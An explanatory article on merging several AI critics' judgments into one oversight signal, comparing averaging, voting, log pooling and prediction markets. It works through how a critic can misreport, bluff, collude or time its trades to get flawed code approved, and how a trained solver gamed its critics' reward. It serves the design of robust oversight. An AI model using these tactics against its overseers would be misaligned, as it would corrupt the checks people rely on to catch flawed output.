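# Manipulation resistance when many AI critics are combined into one oversight signal

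## How many AI judgments become one signal, and what counts as manipulation

AI models now check much of the work that other AI models produce. A model may estimate the chance that a piece of code hides a flaw, or grade an answer for accuracy. A *critic* is a model that judges another system's output, usually by giving a probability or a score. An overseer, meaning the person or organisation responsible for the system, often asks several critics and merges their answers into a single number or verdict, called the *oversight signal*. The procedure for merging them is the *combining rule*. A *manipulator* is a participant that wants a particular result and tries to push the signal away from the truth. How far one manipulator can push it is an old question in the study of voting, forecasting and markets.

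### Why an overseer asks more than one critic

One reason to use AI critics is that people cannot read everything that models write. Another is that on some tasks the models are more capable than the people checking them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the lack of a reliable training signal under these conditions as a central problem of scalable oversight, the study of how weaker supervisors can check stronger systems. Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become the bottleneck.

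A single critic has biases, though. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) lists several that earlier studies found in language models acting as judges. Some favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own answers, and some rate nearly everything close to the maximum. A panel of different models should dilute these biases. If N critics make independent errors that centre on the truth, the variance of their average is 1/N of a single critic's. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 gives a similar result for voting. If voters are independent and each is better than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces much of the appeal of AI panels to this theorem. Both results assume that errors are independent and that every participant reports its honest judgement.

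The harm a distortion does depends on how the overseer uses the combined signal. When the signal is a training reward, its errors end up in the trained model's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked four models "Is the answer correct?" about each solution that a solver model produced during training, averaged the log-probabilities they gave to "Yes", and trained the solver to raise that average.

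The combined signal can also act as a gate. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) built committees of one to six models that accept an AI-written database query only if every member judges it correct, and otherwise send it to human review. They chose unanimity because accepting a wrong query does more harm than sending a good one to a person. Under this rule, a manipulator who sways one member can stop a good query from being accepted, but a bad query gets through only if every member approves it.

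The signal may also be only an alert. In Anthropic's tool, a team of agents searches each proposed code change for bugs in parallel, tries to verify what it finds, ranks the results by severity and posts one summary comment. A person still decides whether to approve the change. A distorted alert does harm indirectly, because a reviewer who sees no warning may look less closely.

### One panel under four combining rules

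Suppose five critics each estimate the probability that a code change contains a hidden flaw, and the system blocks the change when the combined estimate is 0.65 or above. Four critics are honest and report 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80. The fifth critic's own estimate is 0.74, but it would benefit if the change were approved.

The *mean*, or linear pool, is the sum of the reports divided by their number, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. An overseer who trusts some critics more can give their reports more weight. Acharya and colleagues take the unweighted mean as the standard rule for AI panels. If the fifth critic honestly reports 0.74, the mean is 0.742 and the system blocks the change. If it reports 0.02 instead, the mean falls to 0.598 and the change passes. Lowering its report by 0.72 lowers the mean by a fifth of that amount, but any report below 0.28 would have been enough for the change to pass.

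A *majority vote* turns each report into a yes or a no and takes the more common answer. (An odd number of critics avoids ties on yes-or-no questions, but with three or more possible labels the overseer also needs a tie-breaking procedure.) If each critic votes to block at 0.65 or above, the vote is five to none when the fifth critic is honest and four to one when it is not, so the change stays blocked either way. However, the vote discards how far each score is from the threshold, so a critic at 0.66 counts as much as one at 0.99.

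The *logarithmic pool*, also called the geometric pool, averages log-odds. It converts each probability p to ln(p/(1−p)), takes the mean, and converts the result back to a probability. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that geometric pooling can have an epistemic justification, whereas linear pooling has only a procedural one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the rule is exact in some cases, including when two reports repeat the same evidence. Critics that have all read the same code change are close to that case. But the logarithmic pool gives great weight to confident reports. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as a virtue, because an expert who assigns a very low probability may well know something, but in the example it helps the manipulator. The pool is 0.744 with an honest fifth critic and about 0.52 when that critic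 reports 0.02. A report of 0.001 would lower it to 0.37, while the mean of the probabilities cannot fall below 0.594 whatever the fifth critic reports.

When the combining rule is a *market price*, critics trade on a shared probability, and the price after trading is the panel's estimate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studies such a market with ten language-model agents. Over three rounds, the agents took turns in random order. Each saw the current price and bought shares in the answer it favoured if its confidence in that answer exceeded the price. Each agent started with $100 and kept its winnings from question to question, so accurate agents gained more influence. The market was a *logarithmic market scoring rule* (LMSR), an automated market that pays each trader the change in logarithmic score that its trade causes.

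The final price in a market of this kind may not average the traders' beliefs. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, point out that when traders do not learn from one another, the final price reflects only the most recent trader's beliefs. If the fifth critic traded last and had enough funds, the price would end at 0.02. If it traded first, the other four would raise the price again, and the last of them would set the final price.

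### Error, fault, misreporting and collusion

A report of 0.02 looks the same whatever produced it, and four quite different things can produce it or something like it.

In the ordinary case, *honest error*, the critic reports its actual estimate and the estimate is wrong. Adding critics helps only if they err on different items. Kohli put 1,000 language-inference questions to nine models from seven families, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced less than one such question. A model trained against a panel can learn where the panel errs, even when every critic reports its actual estimate. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the solver first improved at grade-school mathematics. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the four critics' average reward kept rising, because the solver had found empty, formulaic reasoning that most of them endorsed.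 *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives shared errors as part of the reason why combining several reward models reduces this kind of gaming but doesn't end it.

In a *technical fault*, the combining rule receives a number that is not the critic's estimate. Acharya and colleagues describe software that records a zero when a critic refuses to answer or returns text that the software cannot read. Across their 13 models, this happened on 0.59% of items in one benchmark and 3.38% in another, and the smallest model failed on 33% of the multilingual items in the latter. If such a zero replaces the fifth critic's estimate, the mean is 0.594 and the flawed code passes, though no one intended it to. Under the logarithmic pool, a single zero makes the combined result zero. Kohli avoided this kind of one-sided fault by replacing unreadable answers with random labels.

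In *strategic misreporting* by one participant, a critic reports something other than its actual estimate because of an *outside interest*, meaning anything it gains from the verdict itself, apart from its score for accuracy. Such an interest could plausibly arise when the model that wrote the code is also a critic on the panel. Ullah and Serwadda measured their committees with and without the author model among the judges, since self-judging may introduce optimism. Optimism is an honest bias, but a model with an outside interest in getting its code accepted could use the same position to misreport. Faults occur regardless of what is at stake, whereas a manipulator can report honestly on ninety-nine changes and misreport on the one that affects its interest, so a good record on past items is weak evidence against manipulation.

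*Collusion* means that two or more participants coordinate their reports for joint gain. Suppose the critic that reported 0.70 colludes with the fifth critic, and both report 0.48. The mean is then 0.646 and the change passes, though neither report looks as odd as 0.02 did. Collusion does not require an outside interest. Neyman and Roughgarden discuss experts who are all paid under the same scoring rule and can coordinate their reports to exploit arbitrage, at the expense of whoever pays them. Close agreement does not prove collusion, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes without communicating.

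### Three routes to a distorted signal

The fifth critic in the example tried to influence the combined signal in the most direct way, through its own report. How much that report affects the signal depends entirely on the combining rule.

A critic can also influence the other critics' reports. Many panel designs allow this. Acharya and colleagues mention some in which judges see each other's scores and revise their own, and others in which judges argue before reaching a verdict. Suppose the fifth critic offers a plausible but false reason to think the code safe, and each of the other four lowers its estimate by 0.10. The fifth critic can then report 0.64, which is within the range of the others, and the mean comes to 0.642. A rule that discards outliers would not remove any of these reports. Begin and colleagues saw something similar in debates where most of the agents were adversarial,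 as misleading arguments spread faster than the honest agents could correct them. In a prediction market, a trader who sees a low price may treat it as information and lower their own estimate. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) includes this kind of learning in its model as one reason a distortion can last.

The remaining route to manipulation is through *resolution*, the event or procedure that settles what was true and so determines each participant's score. An overseer might score the five critics against a later audit of the code. A critic that can influence the audit can make its false report be scored as accurate and be rewarded for it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, distinguishes outcome manipulation, which changes the event itself, from resolution manipulation, which interferes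 with the step from evidence to payout. Nechepurenko separates both from price manipulation because the remedies differ. Making a price expensive to move, for example, gives no protection against someone who bribes a participant in the event. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a financial example, in which a trader who holds a bet on an asset's price trades the asset shortly before the bet settles.

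Manipulation is a greater risk when the people who bet on an outcome also decide it. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models two players, Alice and Bob, who trade in turn on a number and then cast the votes whose average becomes that number. If Bob is unlikely to trade, the price Alice sets is an informative forecast. If Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice sets a price that gives him an incentive to vote the same way she does, and they split the profit. Their votes need not match what either of them observed. A panel of critics has much the same structure when an overseer scores the critics against their own consensus.

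### Why markets might correct a distortion

Much of the literature on prediction markets holds that attempts at manipulation are short-lived, because other traders can profit by correcting a distorted price. Suppose the fifth critic has pushed the price to 0.02, and another trader puts the probability of a flaw at 0.74. A share that pays 1 if the code is flawed costs about 0.02 and is worth 0.74 to that trader in expectation. The trader therefore expects to profit from buying shares, which also raises the price. Averaging has no such correction, because the four honest critics submit their numbers without ever learning that the fifth reported 0.02.

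The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that the likely presence of manipulators makes prices more accurate on average. He concedes that a manipulator's trade moves the price if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. But other traders expect to profit from manipulators, so they trade more and gather more information when manipulators are likely to be present. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) derives a version of this result in a formal model where the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. Hanson does not present the result as a guarantee. The argument relies on four conditions, and a panel of AI critics could fail to meet any of them.

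- There must be money at stake, or some equivalent that the participants act to gain. Traders who correct a price need funds to do it with and a reward that justifies the effort.
- The manipulator must face informed opponents, who know that the price is wrong and trust their own knowledge over it. Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, or when another platform offered a separate estimate of the same probability.
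- Opponents need time to respond after the distortion and before the overseer reads the price. Sometimes even a long time is too short: when Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by five percentage points in real markets, later traders undid part of the change, but the effect was still visible after 60 days.
- The resolution must be trustworthy. Betting against a false price pays only if the truth eventually decides who wins. If the manipulator can sway the audit, or if nobody ever finds out whether the code was flawed, a trader who knows better has little reason to bet.

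## Scoring rules and markets when each critic cares only about its score

Suppose for now that each of the five critics wants only the highest accuracy score it can get and doesn't care whether the code change goes through. A well-chosen scoring rule then makes honesty the best strategy for a critic that reports once and acts alone. Honesty can stop being the best strategy when a critic trades several times, competes with other critics for a single prize, or coordinates with them.

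### Paying for the true probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment, and the simplest such rule can reward exaggeration. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, describes a rule that pays one dollar for each percentage point a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes an event has a 65% chance and reports 65% expects $54.50 (65% of $65 plus 35% of $35). Reporting 100% raises the expected payment to $65.

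Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score.

The Brier rule, also called the quadratic rule, is strictly proper and charges for squared error. Let x be 1 if the code is flawed and 0 if it is not. A critic that reports r loses (r − x)². If its actual probability is p, its expected loss is

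p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The critic can't affect the last term, so it does best by setting r = p, and any other report lowers its expected score by the square of the distance from p. The fifth critic, which believes 0.74, could report 0.27 and get the change approved under the mean. That would lower its expected score by 0.47², or about 0.22, so a critic with no outside interest has no reason to do this.

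The logarithmic rule gives a score of b·ln(r) if the code is flawed and b·ln(1 − r) if it is not, where b sets the scale. It is also strictly proper, because a critic that believes p but reports r lowers its expected score by b times the *relative entropy*, p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is zero only when r = p. Unlike the Brier loss, which never exceeds 1, the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) think this makes the rule less attractive for contracts. It would also be a nuisance for AI panels, since a zero recorded by mistake would give the critic an infinite loss if the code turned out to be flawed.

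*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) describes how every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions can be built from a strictly convex curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1. If a critic reports r, its score is read from the tangent to G at r, and equals the tangent's height at 1 if the answer is yes or at 0 if it is no. If the critic believes the probability of yes is p, its expected score is the height of that tangent at p. Each tangent lies below G except where it touches the curve, so the critic maximizes its expected score by reporting p, which selects the tangent that touches G at p.

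### From the logarithmic score to a market

Paying every critic a separate score gets expensive, and critics that repeat one another all collect. Hanson's market scoring rule instead passes a single score along a line of traders. As Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, describe it, the market holds a current probability p, and any trader may replace it with a new probability p′. When the truth comes out, the trader receives the score of p′ minus the score of p. With the logarithmic score this is the LMSR, and the payment is

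b·ln(p′/p) if the code is flawed, and b·ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is not.

Each trader in effect pays its predecessor the score for the price p it found and receives the score for its own price p′. The trader cannot change p, so this payment does not affect which p′ is best. A trader with only one chance to move therefore does best by moving the price to its belief. A critic that already agrees with the price has nothing to add and expects to earn nothing.

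Suppose three critics trade in turn with b = 100, starting from one half:

| Trade | Payment if flawed | Payment if sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | +33.6 | −51.1 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | +13.4 | −40.5 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | −6.5 | +22.3 |
| Total | +40.5 | −69.3 |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last prices. The operator pays out 40.5 if the code is flawed and takes in 69.3 if it is sound. The operator loses the most when the price moves from one half to certainty in the right answer. That loss is b·ln(1/0.5) = b·ln 2, or 69.3 here, no matter how many trades are made.

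Most users of such a market see shares rather than scores. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the equivalent share version. Let y be the number of outstanding shares that pay 1 if the code is flawed, and n the number that pay 1 if it is sound. The market keeps a cost function,

C = b·ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a "flawed" share is the slope of C in y, which is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). Someone who raises this price from p to p′ by buying "flawed" shares pays b·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)) for them. If the code is sound, the shares are worthless and the buyer loses that sum, just as in the scoring version. If the code is flawed, the shares pay out and the net gain comes to b·ln(p′/p).

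For any given move of the price, a larger *liquidity parameter* b increases the loss to a trader who is wrong and the profit to a trader who is right. The operator's maximum loss also grows in proportion to b.

### Critics that trade more than once

The argument for honesty applies to a trader's only trade or its last one. A trader who will trade again may do better by misleading the others and then profiting from their mistakes. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) found that whether this is profitable in an LMSR depends on how the traders' pieces of evidence relate to each other.

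In one of the two cases studied, the traders' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. For example, a batch of products may be made from either good or bad materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are bad, and each customer sees only whether their own product broke. In this case, honest trading is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by departing from it alone. It is the only equilibrium if every observation carries some information and different observations lead to different beliefs. The traders' evidence partly overlaps, so a trader who waits lets others use up the profit.

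In the other case, the pieces of evidence are independent and jointly decide the outcome, as votes decide an election. Here honest trading is not an equilibrium if any trader moves more than once. Each piece of evidence is worth more to someone who knows the others, so traders want to learn others' evidence before revealing their own. When Chen and colleagues gave each trader one move and let one of them choose whether to go first or second, that trader chose to go first in the product case and second in the voting case.

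Their example of a bluff uses two coins and a market on whether both came up heads. A code review can have the same structure. Suppose a flaw exists only if one module leaves an input unchecked and another module uses that input unsafely. The two conditions are independent and each has a probability of one half, so the price starts at 0.25. Critic A reads the first module, critic B reads the second, and they trade in the order A, B, A.

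Suppose A finds that the input is checked, so it knows there is no flaw. If it honestly moves the price to 0, it earns b·ln(1/0.75), about 0.29b. If it instead raises the price to 0.50, as though the input were unchecked, it loses 0.41b on that trade, but half the time B will have found unsafe use and will raise the price further. If A were always honest, B would believe it completely and raise the price to 1 in those cases, and A could then lie and collect an unlimited profit by moving the price back to 0. So A cannot always be honest in equilibrium.

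Chen and colleagues found an equilibrium for the version in which A's first move is either honest or made as if its coin were heads. With fair coins, A plays honestly two-thirds of the time and otherwise acts as if it had seen heads, whatever it saw. B allows for this and stops at 0.75. When A bluffs, it loses 0.41b and then has an even chance of gaining 1.39b. Its average gain is 0.29b, the same as it would earn by playing honestly.

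The last trade in this game corrects the price, so the harm falls on B and on any overseer who reads the price early. The problem is worse when there is no fixed last trade. Chen and colleagues prove that when the evidence is independent and trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all of the evidence after a finite number of trades. They propose shrinking the payments for later trades by a constant factor, which makes it less profitable to come back and exploit a bluff. The price then converges on the fully informed probability at an exponential rate. A simpler remedy is to allow each critic one trade in a fixed order, but early critics then cannot respond to what later ones reveal. The three-round market of Begin and colleagues made bluffing possible.

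It is not obvious which case describes a panel of AI critics. If they all read the same code and each notices or misses a flaw independently, the reassuring result applies. If the overseer divides the code among them, the coin game may be a closer match. The shared errors that Kohli measured fit neither case, because those critics' mistakes remain correlated even after conditioning on the truth. Chen and colleagues do not analyze such evidence.

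### Knowledge that never reaches the price

Even when no trader bluffs, a market can fail to combine what its traders know. Suppose one module sends a distance in either metres or feet, another reads it as either metres or feet, and the code is flawed if the units differ. Critic A sees only the sender and critic B only the receiver. If all four combinations are equally likely, each critic still puts the chance of a mismatch at one half after seeing its module. However long they trade honestly, the price stays at 0.5, even though their combined information would show whether the code is flawed. Averaging their reports would also give 0.5.

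*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) uses a four-state example with this structure to introduce a condition called *separability*. A question is non-separable if, for some starting probabilities, every trader expects the same value v whatever it has privately observed, even though v is wrong in at least one state that might be the true one. Otherwise, it is separable. Ostrovsky proved that when a question is separable, the price converges on the true value in every equilibrium under any strictly proper market scoring rule. When it is non-separable, the price fails to converge on the true value in at least one equilibrium for some starting probabilities.

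The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who knows the traders' strategies and sees only the prices. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while two different values were still possible, separability would guarantee that some trader could keep making a profit by correcting the price. A trader maximising its earnings would take that profit.

Any question that pays out in exactly one state of the world is *separable*, so the coin game qualifies. Its price would approach the truth in the limit despite the bluffing, but this helps little if the overseer closes the market after a few rounds. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends the theorem to markets on several questions at once, and shows that the same condition determines whether traders who think only about their current trade will pool their information. Asking several questions would also help with the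 units, because a market on "does the sender use feet?" gives A a reason to reveal what it saw.

A market can still work when a question is non-separable. If receivers used feet a little less often than metres, A's estimate would depend on what it had seen, and its first trade would reveal that. But separability doesn't guarantee success outside the model. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) states the result for traders with common priors, meaning they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Critics from different model families may not have common priors. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in the traders' private information can make a separable question non-separable. Their remedy is to let traders acquire more information.

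### Prizes for the best critic

Overseers may prefer to rank critics and keep the best one. This changes the incentive even if the ranking uses a strictly proper score, because each critic is then rewarded for beating the others rather than for scoring well.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 0.2 chance. If it reports 0.95 instead, it gets the better score whenever the event happens, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 0.8. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on the machine-learning platform Kaggle, used similar reasoning. He modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as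 the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

No fixed formula for picking a winner fully solves the problem. A deterministic contest has finitely many possible results while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do just as well as the truth. Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

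1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others),

where the score is strictly proper and lies between 0 and 1. In the example, with Brier scores, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it is honest and 49.4% if it reports 0.95.

However, the lottery hardly distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones, since nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. When there are many questions, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's probability of winning the prize then approaches 1 as the number of independent questions grows. Honest reporting remains the best strategy provided that forecasters learn nothing about one question from another. That condition could easily fail if the questions concern a hundred code changes by the same author.

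Exaggeration does not always hurt the combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues add, however, that better combining methods can make use of honest reports.

### Two critics that coordinate

Strict properness protects against one critic acting alone. Suppose instead that two critics, which believe 0.6 and 0.8, compare notes before reporting. Their Brier losses are:

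| Reports | Joint loss if flawed | Joint loss if sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Their combined score rises by 0.02 whatever the truth is, and each critic has a reason to agree to the deal. The critic that believes 0.6 expects to lose 0.01 by reporting 0.7, but it expects its partner to gain 0.03 by moving from 0.8 to 0.7. The partner expects the same loss for itself and the same gain for the first critic. Both are better off only if they have a way to share the gain.

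Chun and Shachter call a riskless joint gain of this kind *arbitrage*, and prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question allows it whenever the colluders disagree. In their proof, the colluders all submit the report at which the slope of the convex curve G equals the average of its slopes at their separate beliefs. Under the Brier rule, this report is the mean of their beliefs, and the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two critics at 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as two at 0.4 and 0.6. Under the logarithmic rule, the shared report is the logarithmic pool. Scoring critics against each other does not prevent this, because a coalition that leaves out at least one critic can still gain at the others' expense. Freeman and colleagues credit French (1985) with the original observation for the Brier rule and similar rules, and note that market scoring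 rules are also vulnerable.

In the example, collusion leaves the panel's mean unchanged, but the overseer can no longer tell that the critics disagreed or which of them was more accurate. Collusion can do more damage under other combining rules. If critics vote to block at 0.65 or above, the honest pair splits one to one, but the colluding pair votes two to zero.

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper rule could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, as long as every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. But with five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, their formula can require payments above 10¹³. Scaling all the payments down makes the rewards in other cases so nearly equal that they hardly motivate anyone. Freeman and colleagues also propose more practical rules with weaker incentives. One pays $1 for a report on the correct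 side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Colluders can't make a riskless gain under this rule, but a critic that believes the probability is 0.6 is paid the same for reporting 0.9 as for reporting 0.6.

Neyman and Roughgarden then found a strictly proper rule with no arbitrage, in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021). As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains, one part of the payment makes a coalition's total depend only on the average of its reports, and the other ensures that changing this average lowers that total under at least one outcome. Two colluding critics who believe 0.6 and 0.8 therefore receive the same total if they both report 0.7.

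The rule stops critics from colluding for a guaranteed gain, but they can still collude to raise their expected rewards. In one version with two critics, each critic's reward is its own Brier score, minus the other's Brier score, minus the probability the other gave to the actual outcome. If both believe an event has probability 0.8 and report that, each expects a reward of −0.68. If both report 0.2 instead, each expects −0.32, and the panel's mean falls from 0.8 to 0.2. This is much worse for an overseer than the original problem. Each critic could expect an even higher reward by secretly reporting 0.8 while the other reports 0.2, so the collusion requires trust, but copies of a single model might trust each other easily.

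Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper rule prevents such expected gains. Edwards claims to have found one. It pairs forecasters at random and pays each the difference between its own Brier score and its partner's. But the proof considers colluders who are paired with each other. If two colluders are each paired with an outsider, they still gain 0.02 by both reporting 0.7. The question therefore looks unsettled for critics that can share their earnings.

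Banning discussion among the critics would make coordination harder, but it might also make their judgments less accurate. Freeman and colleagues note that deliberation in small groups can improve human forecasts, although it also gives people an opportunity to collude.

### What a reward is for a trained model

These theorems describe agents that want money and plan how to get it. A human trader fits that description reasonably well, but a language model may not. Chen and Vaughan note that machine learning uses the same scoring rules as loss functions. Training uses the score to adjust the model so that reports that scored well become more likely. A strictly proper score then favours accurate probabilities because they score best on average, whether or not the model wants anything. After training, the score matters only if the model responds to being told about it, or if the overseer uses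 it to give some critics more influence.

Human colluders need a way to split their gains, but several copies of one model do not if the overseer trains them on the sum of their scores. Training then favours whatever raises the total, even if it lowers an individual copy's score.

The theorems on bluffing and separability also assume risk neutrality, meaning that a trader cares only about its average payment. Training that maximises average reward should come close to this. Keeping only the top-scoring critic does not, because it favours critics that gambled and won. A critic that carries its funds from one question to the next may instead trade too cautiously, since one large loss would end its influence. A lottery also helps here. If the only reward is a chance at a single prize, any participant that prefers winning to losing wants the highest possible chance, whatever its attitude to risk.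 Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that a market on a separable question can still fail to combine information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision. The starting price, which the operator chooses, can then affect how much information the market combines.

The other assumption to check is that a critic ignores how its current trade affects its later ones. Without that assumption, honest trading doesn't follow directly from the scoring rule. Ostrovsky notes that traders become almost truthful when later payments count for very little. The operator of a human market can reduce the weight of later trades only through the payments, but an overseer who trains critics can also choose what the training rewards. A critic gains nothing by bluffing if each trade is scored separately, with no credit for later profits, but training on total earnings over several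 rounds could teach it to bluff. An overseer could test for this by giving a critic the same evidence in a one-round market and in the first round of a longer one, and comparing the prices it sets.

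## Theory of a market participant who wants a particular verdict

Suppose the fifth critic gains something if the overseer approves the code change. A proper scoring rule still lowers the critic's expected payoff for a false report, and in an LMSR this loss is easy to calculate. The critic has a reason to distort the price whenever approval is worth more to it than the loss, unless other traders can correct the price before the overseer reads it.

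### What a distortion costs

Let p be the probability of a flaw given everything the critics know, and suppose the price has already reached p. Moving the price to p′ then costs a critic as much in expectation as reporting p′ under the logarithmic score, which is b times the relative entropy:

b·[p·ln(p/p′) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))].

Statisticians also call the relative entropy the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p′ from p. A trader who moves the price back from p′ to p receives the manipulator's payments with the signs reversed, so this trader expects to gain exactly what the manipulator expects to lose.

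With b = 100, a critic that moves the price from 0.74 to 0.60 loses 21.0 units if the code is flawed and gains 43.1 if it is sound, for an average loss of 4.3. Whoever moves the price back to 0.74 expects to gain 4.3 but has a 26% chance of losing 43.1.

The cost of a small price move grows roughly with the square of its size, so small distortions are very cheap. Moving the price from 0.74 to just under the blocking threshold of 0.65 costs only 1.9 units, while pushing it to 0.02 would cost 233, so a manipulator that knows the threshold has no reason to make the larger trade. If the honest price were 0.66, crossing the threshold would cost about 0.02 units, although a wrong verdict also matters less when the case is that close.

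The formula measures how much profit the critic gives up compared with honest trading, so a manipulating critic may still profit. Suppose the price is at 0.50 when the fifth critic arrives. An honest move to 0.74 has an expected profit of 12.0 units. A move to 0.60 has an expected profit of 7.7 units, which is 4.3 less. An overseer who looks for manipulators among the critics that lose units would miss this one.

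### The last trader

Nobody can correct a false price after the last trade. If the fifth critic trades last and values an approval at more than 1.9 units, it does best to leave the price just under 0.65. If it trades earlier, a better-informed critic can later collect the 1.9 units and restore the price.

Even then, the correction may be incomplete if traders also learn from the price, as in the model of Rasooly and Rozzi. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large, biased trader among others who partly herd toward the market price. It also notes that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from platforms such as the Iowa Electronic Markets, which limited each trader's exposure to a few thousand dollars. That evidence is a poor guide to a market with one very well-funded participant.

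The most obvious remedy is to raise b, which raises the cost of any given distortion in proportion. To deter a critic that values an approval at V units, the overseer in the example needs a b of about 54V, which makes the operator's worst-case loss, b·ln 2, 37V. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the bound as b·ln N for a question with N possible answers that start with equal probabilities. The expected loss is smaller. *LOPMM* (2026) gives it, when the closing price is correct, as b times the divergence of the opening price from the closing price. For a market that opens at 0.50 and closes at 0.74, this is 6.4V. An overseer who rewards critics with points may not mind, but one who rewards them with money or computing time would spend several times the manipulator's stake on every code change.

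Another remedy is to hide which trade is last. Suppose the market closes with probability α after each trade and an honest critic always corrects a false price at the next opportunity. A push then decides the verdict only with probability α, so it is profitable only if the manipulator's interest in the verdict exceeds the cost divided by α. With α = 0.2, the required interest rises from 1.9 units to 9.3. Pushing again after each correction doesn't help, since every attempt has the same cost and the same chance of being final. *Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (Lin, Michayluk and Zou, 2023) found that price dislocations at the end of opening and closing auctions became less likely when three stock markets introduced random ending times.

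Random closing also loses information. With α = 0.2, there is only a 41% chance that all five critics get to trade. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), which uses random stopping for a related purpose, describes the same tradeoff between ending a market too soon and letting it run too long. An overseer could reduce the problem by letting every critic trade once before the random closing begins.

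### Limits on each trade

Neither remedy deters a participant that doesn't care about its market profit. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studies this extreme case. Its example is a market on how many citations a paper will receive. The paper's author, an assistant professor facing a tenure decision, would willingly lose money to push the price toward 1.

In the basic model, the manipulator trades once, then an honest trader trades, and the result depends on what the honest trader suspects. If the honest trader knows the other is a manipulator, it ignores the trade. If it suspects nothing, the manipulator imitates a trader with the strongest possible evidence, and the honest trader believes it. If the honest trader is unsure, imitating the strongest evidence every time can fail, because such evidence may be so rare that seeing it arouses suspicion. The manipulator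 then imitates a trader with one of the several strongest pieces of evidence, chosen at random.

Huang and Shoham designed their remedy for the unsuspecting trader, who is the easiest to fool. The market runs for several rounds, and no single trade may move the price by more than a limit L. A trader who stops short of the limit has moved the price all the way to its belief, which reveals its evidence. A trader faking extreme evidence usually keeps hitting the limit for longer than an honest trader. The operator can therefore use the price at the moment all but one trader have revealed their evidence.

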